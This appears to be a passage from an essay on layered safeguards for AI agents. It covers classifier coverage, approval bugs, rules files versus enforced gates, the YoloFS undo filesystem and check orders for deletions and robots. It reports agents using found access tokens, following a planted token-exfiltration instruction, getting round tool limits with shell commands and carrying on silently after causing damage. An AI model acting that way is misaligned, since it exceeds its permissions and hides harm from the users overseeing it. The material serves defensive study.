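Suppose 90% of dangerous actions reach a classifier that catches 89% of them, the rate in Anthropic's test with planted commands. Then 1 − 0.90 × 0.89, or about 20%, get through. About half of these never reach the classifier, so 10% of dangerous actions would get through even if the classifier were perfect. The 90% must be a share of dangerous actions rather than of all actions, because an attacker who knows which paths bypass the classifier will use them.

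### Decisions that don't control the action

An action can run even after a check correctly rejects it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in public workflows for n8n, a program that links web services into automated sequences. They ran the last part of each workflow twice with the same content, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject".

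Of 59 comparable workflows, four carried out the protected action after "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer before they sent a reply to a customer, queued a video or published a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the status as "Approved". All four contain an approval step, so anyone who checked only for that step would consider them protected. Deng and colleagues picked workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so the 7% failure rate may not hold for n8n workflows in general.

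An approval can also become outdated. In a simulated bank, a person approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve, but another payment reduced the balance before the transfer ran. With each of three models, the harness made the transfer anyway in all four such cases. A guard should check the conditions again immediately before the action.

Approval systems can also waste work by failing to carry out approved actions. After a pause, CrewAI, a widely used framework, stopped all 672 rejected actions but also failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved ones. Users have a good reason to turn approvals off if half the actions they approve are not carried out.

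### Two reviewers, the same misses

In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, the classifier alone caught 89.0% of commands. If either the classifier or the person could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

The classifier missed 116 commands and people missed 910. If their errors had been independent, the expected number that both missed would have been:

1,053 × (116 / 1,053) × (910 / 1,053) ≈ 100

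People caught only 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, so both missed 110 commands. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps both missed some commands because they judged them by their text, which looked harmless.

But overlap explains only part of the disappointing result. People added little mainly because they caught little on their own. Even if the two checks' errors had been independent, the checks would have caught just 90.5% together.

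The test compared the classifier and the testers on the same commands but did not run them in sequence. People who reviewed only the commands a classifier had allowed might pay more attention because they had fewer prompts, or less attention because they assumed the classifier had already removed the dangerous commands.

The value of a second check depends on what share of the first check's misses it catches. A check that caught half of the classifier's 116 misses would cut the overall miss rate from 11% to 5.5%, even if it caught few of the other commands. Such a check probably needs different information from the classifier, so Caper, which runs a command in a container and reports its effects, is a better candidate than another reviewer of the command's text.

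A second check also adds false alarms. If two checks each block 5% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, together they block 9.75%.

When both checks are in the same place, actions that bypass the first also bypass the second. In the example with 90% coverage, adding the testers would reduce the share that gets through only from 19.9% to 19.4%. Raising coverage to 95% instead would reduce it to about 15%.

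### A written rule and an enforced gate

Many teams write rules for a coding agent in a text file, such as AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the model's prompt. The model might not follow these rules. An enforced gate is a guard that blocks a forbidden request even when the model doesn't follow the rules.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare the two. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each faced four kinds of temptation:

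- a route marked "do not use", after the proper route had refused a request
- a destructive administrator command, with a powerful access token left in a file
- a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

Some runs had a one-page rules file that forbade the action, some had a neutral file of similar length, and some had no file. The gate compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden requests, without using a model. Dhuri turned off the agents' usual permission prompts.

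Agents behind the gate attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and in 2 of 45 with it. All five were runs of OpenCode. The agents sent 11 forbidden requests in total, seven of them in one run, and the gate blocked them all.

Dhuri draws no conclusion about whether the rules file changed what agents did at these boundaries. The plan, fixed before the experiment, required at least 20 runs per group for each temptation, but only 15 took place. For three of the four temptations, a scripting error also put the gate in front of every run with the rules file or with no file, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would have succeeded without the gate. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the target in 7 of 45 runs, and the target refused them in three of those seven.

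One result suggests that the file may have helped. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the access token it had found. With the file, it tried to use the token only once, and the gate stopped it. Five runs are too few to show whether the file made the difference.

The file also unintentionally lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests for ordinary programming from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The file's rules required agents to add a special key check for requests that might be repeated, and also to follow each task's instructions exactly. Codex CLI applied the first rule even to tasks that hadn't mentioned a key. Agents can interpret the same written rule differently. A gate avoids this problem, but only for requests that somebody could list in advance.

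Reports from real use show failures of both. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files. In 56 reports, the model didn't follow its instructions, sometimes because the software had dropped them when it shortened a long conversation. In 77, limits on the agent's built-in tools were enforced but didn't cover shell commands. For example, an agent that couldn't read a file with its file tool read it with the command "cat".

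### Undoing file changes

When a dangerous action gets past every check, the only protection left is to undo it. If 20% of dangerous actions get through and the user can undo 80% of those, 4% of all dangerous actions do lasting harm.

In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of cases with a known outcome involved permanent loss, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are probably more likely to report a disaster than a small mistake, so these shares may exaggerate how often damage is permanent. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

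Approval prompts often gave users too little information to prevent the damage. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. In 80 reports, actions ran with automatic approval.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the filesystem should provide the missing information, because it handles every change to a file whichever command makes it. They built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that works with Claude Code and two other agents. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. YoloFS handles the command in four steps:

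1. It saves all changes in a separate store. The agent can work with the changed files, but the user's originals stay as they were.
2. If the component tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.
3. After the command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed. It can return to the state before the command and try something else.
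4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and keeps or discards them. The agent can't approve its own changes or edit the access rules.

The second step is necessary because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code alone failed to prevent the damage in ten. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

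In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held these changes back for the user to review. But the experiment didn't test whether a person would reject them, and a tired user could approve a list of changed files as easily as a command. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so damage was easier to notice than in a large project.

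On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also cut the average number of required user responses from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex with its own sandbox also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS's main advantage is its ability to review and undo changes.

This protection covers files on one computer. YoloFS can't restore a branch that the agent deleted on a shared server, recall an email or reverse a payment.

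### Physical actions

A filesystem can hold a change back because software controls which version of a file a program receives. A robot has no equivalent, since the real movement still has to take place after a successful simulation.

A robot can reverse some physical actions, such as by putting a cup back or closing a door it has opened. But each reversal is another action that takes time and can fail, whereas a filesystem can restore a file exactly. Turning off a stove doesn't remove a burn from the counter, and sweeping up a broken vase doesn't restore it.

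Guards should therefore treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. If a good backup exists, a coding agent can try many changes and correct its mistakes. If an action is irreversible, whether physical or digital, the checks have to prevent the harm, and it is often reasonable to accept a false alarm to do so.

### An order of checks for the branches

The evidence suggests an order for each of the two running examples, though nobody has tested either order as a whole. For the request to "clean up old branches", checks that don't depend on anyone's judgment should come first:

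1. **Limit access.** The code server refuses to let the agent's account delete important branches. This applies whether the agent uses a command, a script or a background program.
2. **Make a backup.** The harness copies the branches before the agent deletes anything.
3. **List the effects.** The software lists the branches that the command would delete. It doesn't need a full sandbox for this, which matters because Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance.
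4. **Check permission.** A classifier compares the list with the user's request. If the user clearly authorised those deletions, the agent can go ahead.
5. **Ask if necessary.** Otherwise, the agent asks, "Only your local branches, or also these 12 on the server?" The list shows what the answer would affect.
6. **Check again and run.** The harness confirms that nobody has added work to those branches since the backup, then runs exactly the approved command. It keeps the backup for a few weeks in case a colleague misses something.

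The question comes late so that it interrupts the user only when the earlier steps leave real doubt, and so that the user has the facts to answer it.

### An order of checks for the microwave

Restoring a backup can't undo a fire, so the robot's checks have to finish before the microwave starts. The first safeguard is the switch on the power supply, which stays off until the guard has finished.

The robot then opens the door and looks inside. A fixed code test blocks the action if there is metal inside or if the robot can't identify an object. It makes sense to consult a safety memory or a language model only after this test, to look for hazards it doesn't cover, such as an egg in its shell or a tightly closed jar. Neither the memory nor the model may override the metal rule.

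If doubt remains, the robot asks the resident a specific question, such as "Is the rim of this bowl metal?" Just before heating starts, the guard confirms that nobody has opened the door since the robot looked inside. During heating, a sensor that detects sparks or smoke can cut the power, which limits the damage but doesn't undo it.

The guard can afford to be strict here, because the usual result of a false alarm is cold soup.
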